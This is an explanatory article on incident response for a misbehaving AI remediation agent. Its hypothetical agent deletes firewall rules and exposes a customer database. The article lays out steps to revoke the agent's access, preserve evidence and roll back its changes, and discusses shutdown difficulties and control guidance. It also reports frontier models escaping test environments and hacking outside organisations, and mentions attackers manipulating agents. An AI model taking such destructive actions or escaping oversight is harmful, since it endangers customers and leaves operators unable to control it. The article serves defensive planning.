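Suppose an online shop lets a remediation agent edit its firewall. Some payments fail because of a fault at the payment company, but the agent concludes that the firewall is the cause. It opens the customer database to the internet, then deletes the rule that lets the shop's servers contact the payment company. Every payment now fails, which raises another alert and starts the agent again.

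Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warns about agents that make one wrong decision and then take further actions based on it. Each extra action is something else engineers have to undo.

The shop has a simple program that compares the firewall's live rules with the approved ones and alerts the on-call engineer to any difference. The agent's own report would be less useful, because the agent believes it is making progress. A sensible order for the response would be:

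1. **Remove the agent's ability to make changes.** The engineer blocks the agent's identity at the firewall's control system, then revokes its keys and login tokens. The block is necessary because some tokens keep working until they expire. If the agent has borrowed an administrator's permissions, the engineer has to revoke those too.
2. **Halt queued work.** The engineer turns off the alerts that start the agent, pauses its queue and stops any other agents or build jobs that are following its instructions. These may act under identities of their own, as Kiro does in Amazon's pipeline, so revoking the first agent's credentials would not stop them.
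3. **Preserve the records.** The engineer copies the current firewall rules, the firewall's change log, the contents of the queue, and the agent's prompts, commands and memory to a place that the agent can't write to. Copying the rules takes seconds and should come first, so that the rest of the copying doesn't delay the repair.
4. **Undo the changes.** The engineer closes the database to the internet, then restores the rule for the payment company. The change log is a better guide to what needs undoing than the agent's account of what it did.
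5. **Look for further damage.** Restoring a rule does not remove an intruder who got in while the database was open. The engineer ends any connections made during that time, and the SOC checks whether anyone copied data. If the database held passwords or keys, the shop replaces them.
6. **Find the cause and restart in stages.** The agent first returns with read-only access, then with approval for every change. It regains wider authority only after the shop has tested the fix on a copy of the incident.
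7. **Report the incident.** The shop tells the affected customers and the agent's supplier, and notifies the authorities if the database leaked.

Reporting comes last in the list, but some of it can't wait. If strangers may have customers' passwords, the shop should warn those customers before it finishes investigating the agent.

The first two steps need to take minutes at most, so the shop has to prepare for them. Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for AWS's customers, advised participants in a NIST workshop to list every role, key and service account an AI system uses. Without this list, the engineer could revoke one key and leave another working.

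### Why shutting down an agent is difficult

An agent that shares an engineer's credentials, as Kiro reportedly did at Amazon, is harder to stop because revoking the credentials would also lock out the engineer, who may be the person best placed to undo the agent's changes. Giving the agent a separate identity avoids this problem. The organisation should also keep an emergency account that no agent can use.

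Stopping an agent halfway through a change can make matters worse. If the agent replaces a firewall rule by deleting the old one and then adding a new one, stopping it between the two steps leaves the firewall with neither. Some network equipment reduces this risk by reversing a change automatically unless someone confirms it within a few minutes.

The shop also loses whatever protection the agent provided. Suppose the same agent triages the SOC's 3,000 daily alerts and, like AIDA in the earlier example, sends 64 of them to analysts. With the agent off, analysts would go from fewer than three alerts an hour to 125. If the agent was also blocking attackers' addresses for 30 minutes at a time, those blocks would soon expire and nobody would renew them. An attacker could provoke the agent into misbehaving so that the shop turns it off.

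Removing only the agent's write access would let it keep investigating. This is reasonable if the agent misjudged the telemetry, but risky if an attacker controls it, because it could still leak data or report that a real attack is harmless. Until the shop knows the cause, turning the agent off and relying on SOAR playbooks for common attacks, with extra analysts on call, would be safer. The playbooks must not depend on the agent, and the analysts need enough practice to work without it.

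Saul recommends preparing a decision tree that covers what a company can isolate without breaking production, and the consequences of doing nothing. For the shop, doing nothing is clearly worse, because an open database is more harmful than a few hours of slow triage. The choice would be harder if the agent had made one doubtful change while defending the shop against a serious attack.

Some safety measures make evidence harder to keep. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend running agents on single-use machines where possible, but any records stored only on such a machine are lost when it shuts down. The agent therefore has to send its records elsewhere as it works. If the agent is a hosted service, some of the evidence is on the provider's servers, and the customer may not be able to get it.

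Restoring yesterday's firewall rules would undo the agent's changes, but it would also erase every legitimate change made since then, including blocks that analysts had placed on real attackers. Reversing only the agent's changes is slower but safer, and it is possible only if the log shows whether the agent or a person made each change.

A company may also want another AI model to help read the records. In a self-assessment, SANS asks companies whether they could switch to their own computing capacity if their model provider refused to process the evidence during an incident. A refusal is plausible because evidence of an attack can look like a request for help with one.

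Before restarting the agent, the shop has to make sure the mistake won't happen again. If planted text caused it, that text may still be in the logs. If the agent stores conclusions from past investigations, its memory may now contain the false diagnosis. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies want executives, once they know the risks, to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. That makes sense for an AI company whose model has broken out of a test, but a shop that needed an executive's permission to pause its agent at three in the morning would lose valuable time. The on-call engineer should be able to stop the agent alone, and a more senior person should approve the restart.

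### What the advice rests on

NIST, NSA and CISA call their practices voluntary, and the May guidance consists of recommendations. Other US cybersecurity rules are binding. Some apply to private companies in particular industries, such as health care and pipelines, while CISA's Binding Operational Directives apply only to federal civilian agencies. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about attackers' agents, refers readers to Binding Operational Directive 26-04, about prioritizing security updates. A company may have a legal duty to report a data breach whether or not an agent caused it.

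The May guidance relies on established security principles and invented scenarios, and contains no measurements of how much each recommendation reduces harm. It acknowledges that gaps in current tests make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. The case for least privilege is still strong, because it limits the damage regardless of what the agent does. Newer ideas, such as giving agents trust scores, have much less support.

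The October practices followed disclosures over the summer by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. TechTarget reports that Anthropic disclosed three such incidents, one of which had gone undetected for months. In several of the summer's cases, the model took advantage of an opening left by accident, such as an internet connection.

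These incidents are good evidence for restricting network access and monitoring agents independently. They are weaker evidence about repairs on live systems, because the models were being tested, in some cases on hacking tasks. They also show little about how to restore a firewall or run a security operations centre while its agent is off.

NIST's own work on the subject is unfinished. In its AI Action Plan, the government had told NIST to include AI in the standards for incident response, as Raunak and Cihon (2026) explained at NIST's May workshop. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November notice about the resulting report, NIST still has to update SP 800-61, its general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, and clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility. If the shop's agent came from a cloud company and ran on another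 company's model, it might be unclear whether the shop, the cloud company or the model's developer should investigate the false diagnosis.

### Criticisms and gaps

One disagreement is about who should watch the agents. Johnson reports that the October practices caution against relying only on AI to monitor other AI. But Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that leading AI companies do almost exactly that in their tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Experts interviewed by CyberScoop, which published Johnson's article, favoured a combination of people, technical controls and AI. A short program can check the shop's firewall by comparing two lists of rules, but judging whether an agent was right to close 3,000 alerts is much harder without another model.

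The agencies also recommend independent auditors. According to Johnson, critics say Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, including METR, and ask why the two companies don't use established security firms. A company that deploys a remediation agent usually can't inspect the model or the supplier's servers and has to accept the supplier's choice of auditor.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October practices leave victims exposed. The criticism is partly unfair, since the agencies tell organisations to coordinate with affected parties and accept reports from outsiders. But the practices address the organisation that runs the agent, and because they are voluntary, a victim can't use them to demand that organisation's logs. Companies therefore need plans for incidents caused by another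 organisation's agent. SANS asks whether a company's plan covers a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its own customers.

The lawyer Hengesbaugh (2026) writes in *Thought for the week* that few organisations have updated their incident plans to cover AI, and recommends starting with a framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group.
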